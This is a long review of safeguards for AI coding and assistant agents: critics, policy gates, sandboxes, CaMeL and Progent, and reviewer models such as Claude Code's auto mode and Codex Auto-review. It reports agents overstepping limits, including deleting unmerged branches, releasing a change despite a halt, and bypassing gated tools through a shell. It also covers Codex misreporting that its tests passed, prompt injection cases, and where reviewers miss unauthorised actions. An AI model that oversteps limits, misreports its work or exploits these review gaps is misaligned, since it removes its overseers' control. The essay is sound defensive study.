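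On HotPotQA, which asks questions that need several facts, three agents succeeded on 57% to 70% of tasks without the critic. With the best of the four versions of the intervention, one agent's success rate did not change, another's fell by 2.3 percentage points, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. MiniMax-M2.1 also lost 30 points on GAIA, a harder set of tasks for general assistants. The only benchmark on which all three improved was ALFWorld, a household text game where the agents nearly always failed. Their gains there were 0.5 to 2.8 points.

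The effect depends on the agent's failure rate without the critic, p, the share of those failures that the interventions rescue, r, and the share of successes that they ruin, d:

```
change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d
```

In an ALFWorld pilot of 50 tasks, one agent had a failure rate (p) of 89%, and the interventions rescued 12% of its failures (r) and ruined 56% of its successes (d). The predicted gain in success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. If an agent with the same r and d failed only 40% of the time, its success rate would fall by about 29 points. The gains and losses balance when p equals d / (r + d), which is 82% here. The pilot is a rough guide, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time has only five or six successes in 50 tasks from which to estimate d.

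A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can still do this damage because false alarms accumulate over a run. If it checks every step and wrongly objects to 5% of them, it will interrupt about 40% of successful ten-step runs at least once. The 1,372 test samples also came from only 21 tasks, so the AUROC may partly reflect the critic's ability to recognise hard tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC, and recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers repairs the failure.

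The agents also reacted badly to interruptions. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first or second step, when the agent already had the right answer. It would then abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interruptions. One agent had a 57% success rate when left alone and 51% with the critic, about the same as the 49% it had when interrupted at random equally often.

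Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to correction, but their own figures partly contradict this. They estimate that a perfect critic, which interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail, would raise MiniMax's success on HotPotQA by 4 points, whereas the actual critic lowered it by 25. False alarms therefore account for most of the damage. Still, 4 points is a small gain. Running the task twice and choosing the better result, again with perfect judgement, would raise success by 11 points. That works for answering questions, but not for actions the agent can't repeat, such as deleting branches.

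The content of the interruption also matters. *FIRE* (2026) intervened when an agent reached a known risky state, for example when it was about to change a database without making a copy. With advice specific to that state, agents took the recommended precaution in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 11 of 24 without intervention and 12 of 24 when they were only told to reconsider. They completed 17 of 28 tasks with the specific advice and 11 of 28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer explanations are not always better, however. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, MiniMax's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

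For the branch clean-up, these results favour raising a specific objection ("these three branches are unmerged") just before the deletion over raising general doubts at every step. However, the formula counts an unfinished clean-up and the loss of a colleague's work as one failure each, and the difference between them matters for a gate. A critic that lowers task success by several points could still be worth having if the runs it stops include the destructive ones.

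### A change that passes every test

Suppose an agent on the same team corrects how an online shop calculates sales tax. All 400 tests pass, a proof shows that the new function meets its specification, and a critic from another company finds no fault. The agent then releases the change to customers, even though that morning the release manager had postponed all releases until Monday because the accounts department was closing the month's books.

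Every check was right about the code, but none included the release manager's decision among its inputs, and more tests would not have supplied it. The team could have agreed in advance that any change that passes the tests may go out unless the release manager has called a halt. Passing the tests would then meet one of the team's conditions for release, and the agent would still have to find out whether there was a halt.

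## Permission rules enforced outside the model

The release manager's order to halt releases until Monday is easy to write as a rule. If the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent has to remember it and apply it correctly. The team can instead enforce it with ordinary software that checks each tool call before it runs, regardless of how highly the agent rates its own work.

### One tool call, from request to log

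Suppose the agent in the branch clean-up has a tool that deletes one named branch, and calls it for a branch on the shared server. In a rule-based system, the harness first runs a hook, a piece of code that it always executes at a fixed moment, here just before a tool call. The hook passes on the tool's name and arguments and waits for a decision before the call can run.

The system has to establish whose authority a tool call draws on. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives each agent a "passport", a digitally signed record of its identity, permitted actions and limits. A passport identifies the agent, but not the person giving it orders. To identify that person, *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) has users sign every message with a secret key and requires each tool call to carry the identifier of the latest verified message. A web page therefore gains no authority by claiming to speak for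 the owner. Signing helps less if the page misleads an agent that is working for the real owner, because the call then carries the owner's authority and only the owner's rules limit it.

Next, the policy decision point compares the call with the rules and returns a verdict. The policy enforcement point holds the call until it receives the verdict, then runs the deletion, returns a refusal to the model as the tool's result, or keeps the call waiting while someone asks the user. The two components can run on different machines. Kodathala's decision point runs on a server for which the agent has no credentials, so a misled agent cannot rewrite the rules.

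Finally, the system logs the decision. Uchibeke's software signs each entry. Kodathala's also puts a fingerprint of the previous entry into each new one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain unless someone rewrites the whole log. The team can later use the log to find out which rule allowed a deletion, but logging doesn't prevent deletions.

### A small policy

A policy for the clean-up might look like this:

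```
for: this user, today
deny    delete_branch   if name is "main" or begins with "release/"
ask     delete_branch   if place is shared and merged is yes
allow   delete_branch   if place is local and merged is yes
allow   list_branches
anything else: deny
```

The decision point checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. If the agent tries to delete all 14 branches on the shared server, the system asks the user about the 11 merged ones (assuming none is a main or release branch). It refuses to delete the three unmerged ones because they match no rule. The agent can delete merged branches on the user's own machine without asking.

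The policy works only if its facts don't come from the agent. The decision point should check on the server whether a branch has been merged. If it accepts "merged: yes" as an argument that the agent filled in, the rule is enforcing a self-assessment. Uchibeke's sample refund policy may have this weakness. It checks the amount, the currency and a reason code. The amount determines how much money leaves the account, but the agent presumably picks the reason code itself.

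### Sandboxes and other routes to the same effect

A sandbox adds a second boundary by limiting which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, even when no rule covers the action. Uchibeke illustrates the difference between sandboxes and rules with an agent that may charge up to $100 and tries to charge $500. A sandbox that permits connections to the payment service allows the charge, while a rule about the amount blocks it. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a prompt injection can still leak data from a sandbox that permits email.

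A hook can inspect a tool call, but if a permitted command starts another program, the hook cannot monitor what that program does. A sandbox enforced by the operating system still restricts the second program.

Rules also fail if the agent has another tool with the same effect. Suppose the policy covers the `delete_branch` tool, but the agent also has a general shell and the user's credential. It can delete the branch by running git in the shell, and no rule applies. Kodathala observed this in tests with two agent systems. When the systems' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed on alongside the checked tools, the model performed the sensitive action with the built-in ones, and the decision point never received a request. An agent may do this without intending to evade the rules, since the shell is the usual way to do such jobs.

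A rule therefore has to cover every way the agent can cause a given effect. The team can switch off overlapping tools, or keep the credential away from the agent and supply it only after a call has passed the check, as Kodathala's system can. It can also put the rule on the shared server. Every deletion passes through that server, so the rule applies whichever tool the agent uses.

### Fixed limits on every call

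Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, checks each call in a fixed order. It refuses the call if the passport is inactive, if the passport does not list the type of action, if no policy exists for the action, or if nobody has verified the agent's identity thoroughly enough. It then tests the call's arguments against each limit. A call that passes goes ahead unless the passport requires approval, in which case the system should return "ask", but the published software does not yet implement this. The median check takes 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

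Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%), compared with none of 879 under the strictest policy.

The strictest policy granted the agent no capabilities and set a transfer limit of $0, so no transfer could have passed. The second figure therefore shows that the hook worked every time, but not that a policy loose enough for ordinary banking would have stopped the same people. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the system. More useful evidence comes from sessions in which participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent. The model requested the transfer, but the software still refused it because the amount was over the limit or the recipient was not on the list.

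### Progent: a policy for each task

Fixed limits suit a banking agent that repeats the same few tasks, but for a general assistant, a policy broad enough for every task would block very little. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task, based on the user's request and the list of tools, which ordinary code then enforces. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. The code checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. After a block, it can end the run, ask the user, or give the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else.

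In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting. Once the agent has found the account name, the model restricts the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the code blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post its summary.

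The weak point is that the model updating the policy reads the same malicious email, and might add a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

A policy update needs no approval if it allows only what the old policy already allowed. Any other update needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because malicious tool results could loosen the policy during an update. The solver fixes this problem if whoever approves the changes is careful.

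On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every update that widened the agent's permissions. The figures therefore measure the quality of the model's policies, not the protection the solver adds. The first policy alone, with no updates, cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a careful user would face few questions.

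Progent gives less protection against overeager actions because it trusts the user's request and uses a model to determine what the request covers. If the model misreads "clean up old branches" as including the shared server, the first policy will allow those deletions and the code will enforce that policy. The solver only prevents later updates from widening the policy. Progent can require a person to review the first policy, which would help here.

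### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. This is difficult because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, an agent needs permission to read an inbox that may also contain hostile instructions.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does not see the emails or web pages that the program will process. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. Whenever the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a separate "quarantined" model extracts it. For a request to pay the plumber's £80 invoice, the program might be:

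```
email   = find_email("plumber's invoice")
account = quarantined_model("Which account should be paid?", email)
send_money(to=account, amount=80)
```

A malicious email cannot add a fourth line to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. But it can supply the wrong account number, which would be just as bad. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their tags. In the invoice example, a policy could block payment to any account whose number came from an email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a recipient's address taken from an untrusted email is still marked as untrusted when it reaches the check.

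*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's original evaluation, in which the protection lowered task success by several points and the system used 2.8 times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model. The design also suits some requests badly. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email lists, the planning model has to write the program without reading the list.

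Later work supports the security result. *AutoDojo* (2026) retested CaMeL with newer models, and under 3% of attacks succeeded. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed about half of the planted instructions in one of the two sets of attacks. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to check a plan before it runs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts the design to multi-agent systems.

CaMeL would probably not have prevented the loss of the unmerged branches unless someone had written a policy about deleting them, because the planner had misinterpreted a trusted request.

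### Rules in a file

Many teams write their rules in a text file that the agent reads when it starts. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare such a file with a gate. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) each worked on up to 20 small programming projects. They worked with no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length, and Dhuri switched off their permission prompts. Three of the agents also worked on tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary, such as by using a destructive shortcut or following an instruction planted in the documentation. The gate, which contained no model, checked their requests against a fixed list of forbidden ones.

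The agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused them in three of those.

The experiment cannot show whether the rules file restrains agents. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script put the gate in front of every such run at three of the four boundaries. Nobody knows what those agents would have done without the gate. Each condition also had only 15 runs at each boundary, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance for drawing any conclusion. The file may have had some influence. In one test, OpenCode without the file used an access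 token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the file, it tried to use such a token in only one run, and the gate blocked the attempt.

The file also did some harm. Codex CLI's score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests.

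The cause was a line in the file requiring a unique key on any request that might arrive twice, such as a payment, so that a repeat would have no further effect. Codex added this requirement where the task had not asked for it, and the hidden tests never sent a key. The file also contained an instruction to implement exactly what each task asked. "False report" is a harsh description, because Codex's reading was defensible and the 11 steps came from only four projects, in which later steps inherited the first mistake. But three agents read the file one way and the fourth read it another way, while the gate applied the same list to all of them. The gate's task was easier, because Dhuri knew in advance which requests to forbid.

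### How much the defences leave open

A defence can stop every attack in a test and still allow many harmful actions that none of the attacks tried. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such actions by testing defences on calls that the agent had not made. They built 10,471 tests from 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, each test being a proposed call at a particular point in a task. In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct call sets the payment to 1,200. Other proposed calls set it to 0.01 or redirect a different payment to a stranger.

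Their main measure is leakage, the share of unneeded calls that a defence allows, weighted by harm:

```
leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed
          / total weight of all unneeded calls
```

The weights run from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Suppose the only unneeded calls are a file read and a payment to a stranger. A defence that allows only the read has a leakage of 1/28, or about 4%, compared with 96% for one that allows only the payment.

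The results below are for defences that used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to write their policies or make their decisions:

| Defence | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 8.8% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 41.5% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 22.7% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 30.9% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
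| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% (smaller sample) | 92.4% | 89.0% |

AC4A writes one access policy per task and never updates it. In Permission Assistant and auto mode, a model judges each call instead of writing rules. The 95% intervals of the first four leakage figures overlap, so they are too close to rank, but auto mode's figure is clearly higher. Progent's figure falls to 3.4% if its answers at every point in a task are counted, as it would run in practice, because its policy narrows as the agent works.

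In the rent task, Progent allowed the correct amount but also three wrong ones, including 0.01. CaMeL refused all four, probably because the new rent comes from a file that outsiders can write to. Leakage is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent can still complete under a defence. Progent and AC4A differ by less than one point in leakage but by 37 points in tasks completed. The effect on task completion also depends on the model. CaMeL lowered completion by only 4 points, instead of 22, when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did both the planning and the acting.

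Sharma and colleagues also built an ideal list of permissions from the benchmark's own solutions. It leaked 0.2% and still allowed 91% of the calls the tasks required. Tight rules can therefore allow most of the work if someone already knows exactly what the task needs, though that is difficult to know in advance.

When the researchers ran Progent twice on identical inputs, the two runs agreed on only 92.5% to 95.3% of verdicts. The code applies a given policy the same way every time, but the model writes a slightly different policy in each run. The researchers also found that a standard AgentDojo attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence, so a low attack success rate on that benchmark is no longer good evidence for a defence. Progent's reduction in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% was measured with GPT-4o, an old model.

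The study's labels for needed and unneeded calls are a weak point, because AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of them and the rest depend on the researchers' rules for constructing the tests.

### What agents do when a rule stops them

Restrictions change how an agent behaves as well as what it can reach. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks at three levels of restriction. The agent had full administrator rights at the loosest level and was an ordinary user at the middle level. At the strictest level, it was still an ordinary user, but it could reach only a fixed list of websites and could not change most of the file system. Linux enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them.

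Under the strictest policy, every agent's task completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Some of the drop in completion was unavoidable because seven tasks could not be done within the rules. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share with wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%, but the share that stopped early barely increased, from 2.4% to 2.7%.

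The agents mostly kept trying after being refused. Runs with at least one blocked network connection averaged 10.5 such blocks. The researchers read 200 restricted runs on two of the tasks and found that nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a program from source when the agent could not install it the usual way. These workarounds stayed within the policy and often succeeded.

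The same persistence is a problem when a rule protects a colleague's branches, since an agent that cannot delete them one way may try another. The agents may have persisted partly because they saw only ordinary error messages, which look like faults to repair. Giving the reason for a refusal might work better, but it is not always enough. In one of Dhuri's runs, the refusals identified the gate as their source, and OpenCode still sent seven forbidden requests. A harness could count refusals and alert the user after the second or third.

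The study measured how much restrictions hinder agents but did not measure how much harm they prevent. It ran each agent only three times per task at each level, so small differences between agents mean little.

### Can rules cover a vague request?

Rules written in advance don't define what a request such as "clean up old branches" permits. Someone has to interpret the request, which a rule that compares names and numbers cannot do. Strict rules also block legitimate work. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's system blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Uchibeke concedes that his rule language cannot easily express a condition such as "the manager approved and the amount is below the 30-day average". Progent and AC4A avoid this by having a model write the rules, but any misreading by the model then becomes part of the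 rules.

Permission rules do not have to settle what the user meant. They can allow actions that nearly any reading of the request would include and require the agent to ask about the rest. The small policy above lets the agent delete merged local branches but makes it ask before deleting merged shared ones. Suppose that in 100 such requests, 70 users mean only their local branches and 30 mean the shared server as well. A rule that allows shared deletions lets the agent exceed its permission 70 times, and a rule that forbids them blocks deletions that 30 users wanted. Asking avoids both errors if the users answer carefully, but the agent has to ask 100 questions.

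Least privilege also limits the damage when someone misinterprets the request. With a credential that can delete only merged branches, the agent could not delete the three unmerged ones even if a hurried user approved all 14 deletions.

This reply is convincing for the clean-up, where the dangerous actions are few and easy to name. It is weaker for a long programming job, where an agent may run hundreds of different shell commands that nobody listed beforehand. Asking the user to approve each unlisted command would interrupt them constantly, and a list of allowed commands broad enough to prevent that would let some harmful ones through.

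## Separate models that approve or deny actions

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer a reviewer model, a separate model call that approves or denies a proposed action before it runs. During a long programming job, the reviewer can assess commands that nobody listed beforehand, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. It can interpret a request such as "clean up old branches", but it can also misinterpret it.

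### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. It sorts tool calls into three tiers, and its reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reads only the calls in the third:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So do calls that match the user's own "always allow" rules. Auto mode suspends any such rule that would permit arbitrary code, for example one covering every Python command, because the riskiest commands would then skip the review.
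2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. All other calls go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict without any reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the first stage allows the call, it runs. Otherwise, the same model processes the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the provider can reuse most of the computation. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

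Anthropic prompts the classifier to judge an action by what it would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. It then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Next it checks a few exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists, and finally it considers the user's intent. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion.

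In the clean-up, the first stage would probably pass the command that lists the branches and flag the one that deletes them. By default, the classifier trusts the project's folder and the servers configured for its repository, so it would not treat the shared server as external. The decision would therefore depend on how destructive the deletion is and on what the user's four-word request authorises.

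### Misread consent

Anthropic tested the first stage alone and both stages together:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The quick first stage flags about 85 of every 1,000 acceptable calls, and the slower second stage releases all but four of them. The first stage also flags about 93 of every 100 overeager actions, and the second releases about ten of those. The second stage thus removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

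In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a related remark as consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier took this to authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to a new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

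The classifier was fairly good at judging whether an action was dangerous, but worse at judging whether anyone had authorised it. More reasoning may make it worse at judging authorisation, because a model that looks for a reason to approve an action can usually find a remark that resembles permission. The test set is too small to show whether this happens.

### Codex Auto-review

By default, Codex runs its agent in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. Actions within these limits run without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, such as running a command with wider permissions, connecting to the network, editing files outside the folder or opening a new website. Deleting branches on a shared server needs the network, so the reviewer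 would assess that command.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, a written security policy and the likely effect of the action. It may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. The policy is meant to stop leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destruction that is hard to reverse.

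A sample of 10,000 actions illustrates the use of Auto-review at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody.

The sample measures convenience much better than safety. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or how many of the seven denials were justified. They also tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. But users who approve nearly everything are a poor standard, and the reviewer may have been right in some of the disagreements.

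OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. It denied 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When destructive deletions and data tampering were included, it denied 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed with its judgement that the actions it missed were not serious. The 9.7% false-negative rate does not show that Auto-review is stricter than auto mode, whose rate was 17%, because auto mode was tested on actions from real sessions rather than synthetic cases.

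### What each reviewer reads

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes | The relevant ones |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Results of tool calls | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Reviewer's own read-only checks | No | Yes, but rarely |

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It also hides tool results, because prompt injections enter through files and web pages. If instructions in a web page lead the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never sees the page but can still recognise that the user did not ask for this.

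Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on overeager actions, possibly because the record was longer and the agent's framing influenced the verdict. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without access to tool results, the classifier may be unable to identify what a command refers to. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. In the branch clean-up, it can read the 14 names in the deletion command, but not the output showing that three branches are unmerged. Auto-review can read that output and could look up the branches itself, but it is also exposed to the agent's account of events and to any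 hostile text in the results.

A reviewer that reads only the command can also miss what the command does. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The tool also replaced a source file with a comment, which neither the request nor the command revealed. Auto mode allowed the command. The paper's system, CAPER, uses a sandbox to record a command's effects and gives the approver a short report (median 0.9 KB). With the report, the approver blocked the command, and the agent copied the files itself instead. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. This seems a promising way to give a reviewer facts without the agent's commentary, though a deletion on somebody else's server would be harder to try in a sandbox first.

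### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests name the target exactly, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, the researchers listed which targets the agent was allowed to act on and which it had to leave alone. The targets were similar, such as two jobs for the same ticket with different owners.

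Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped review | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. Among the actions that the classifier reviewed, the rate was 70.3%. The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 31.9% (22 of 69) of the authorised ones, so on these tasks as a whole, its verdicts barely indicated whether an action was authorised.

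The branch tasks are the closest to the running example. Anthropic had written that its classifier would block a deletion based on a vague request to clean up branches, but auto mode allowed 17 of the 22 unauthorised actions in these tasks.

The 51 unreviewed edits came from the second tier. The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for removing an item, it edited the list directly, without trying to avoid review, and auto mode treated the edit as ordinary programming. On a real cluster, changing a local list would not normally cancel a job, so the simulation probably exaggerates the gap. But some teams do control live systems through files in a project folder, where an edit can have as much effect as a shell command. Auto-review has a similar limit, because it never examines actions inside the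 sandbox.

The gate helped a little. The same model completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

### Why 81% does not contradict 17%

A false-negative rate depends on which actions are in the test. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so a person had noticed every one. Ji and colleagues built their cases to lie near the boundary of what the user had authorised. A gate that misses 5% of plain oversteps and 80% of ambiguous ones would miss 17% of a collection in which 84% of the oversteps are plain and the rest ambiguous, but 80% of a collection in which all are ambiguous. Ji and colleagues say that the two figures are not directly comparable.

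The labels differ too. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third product, Qwen Code:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions allowed | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
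| Authorised actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each product reviewed the actions of its own agent, so the results do not rank the products. The verdicts are also unstable. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer two more times, it allowed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the benchmark allowed it to delete only that user's files. No reviewer could have known about such a restriction for certain. A large part of the 81% may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor judgement.

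That defence is limited because Anthropic's prompt tells the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, so an unstated scope is a reason to block. If the classifier applied this standard consistently, it would miss fewer of these actions, but it would also block many that users wanted, as it already does on these tasks.

### Telling the reviewer what is allowed

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The false-negative rate fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. The false-positive rate also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code, from 10% to 3% for Codex, and from 29% to 2% for Qwen Code. The added information reduced both types of error, whereas moving a threshold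 usually reduces one and increases the other.

The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence, and none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. However, the researchers had taken these sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were complete and correct, whereas ordinary users would leave things out. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately incomplete requests, agents crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs.

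Using a stronger reviewer helped much less. With the original requests, a stronger OpenAI model allowed 82 of Codex's 84 unauthorised actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding intent, but even a stronger model cannot apply a restriction that nobody wrote down. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5 because the model refused to answer at the second stage in all 197 cases, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

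The experiment also helps to settle the disagreement over tool results. When nine models took the same test, adding tool results to the original requests did not reduce the share of unauthorised actions they allowed (it went from 58% to 62%). Once the requests stated the scope, adding the results reduced that share from 9% to 2%. The difference was largest for job cancellations, where the command contains only an identifier and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. With the scope stated, reviewers allowed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they could not read the results, and 4% when they could. Hiding results therefore weakens review mainly when the scope is clear. These tests did not include hostile text aimed at the reviewer, the danger Anthropic hides the results to avoid.

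Codex's remaining errors have a different cause. Its reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the scope was stated, the reviewer gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated as high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium-risk. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited. The reviewer identified the lack of permission but treated acceptable risk as a substitute for it. An agent that executes its own proposals because they look safe makes the same mistake.

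### Can one model check another?

A model that reviews an agent's actions may share the weaknesses of the agent's own model. In the November test, Qwen Code used the same model for the agent and the reviewer.

OpenAI argues that the main agent and the reviewer have different jobs. Training pushes the main agent to complete the task, so it may treat a boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate model call makes the approval policy easier to test and improve. Anthropic relies more on restricting what the classifier can read, because arguments it never sees cannot persuade it. A separate call should also avoid most self-attribution bias.

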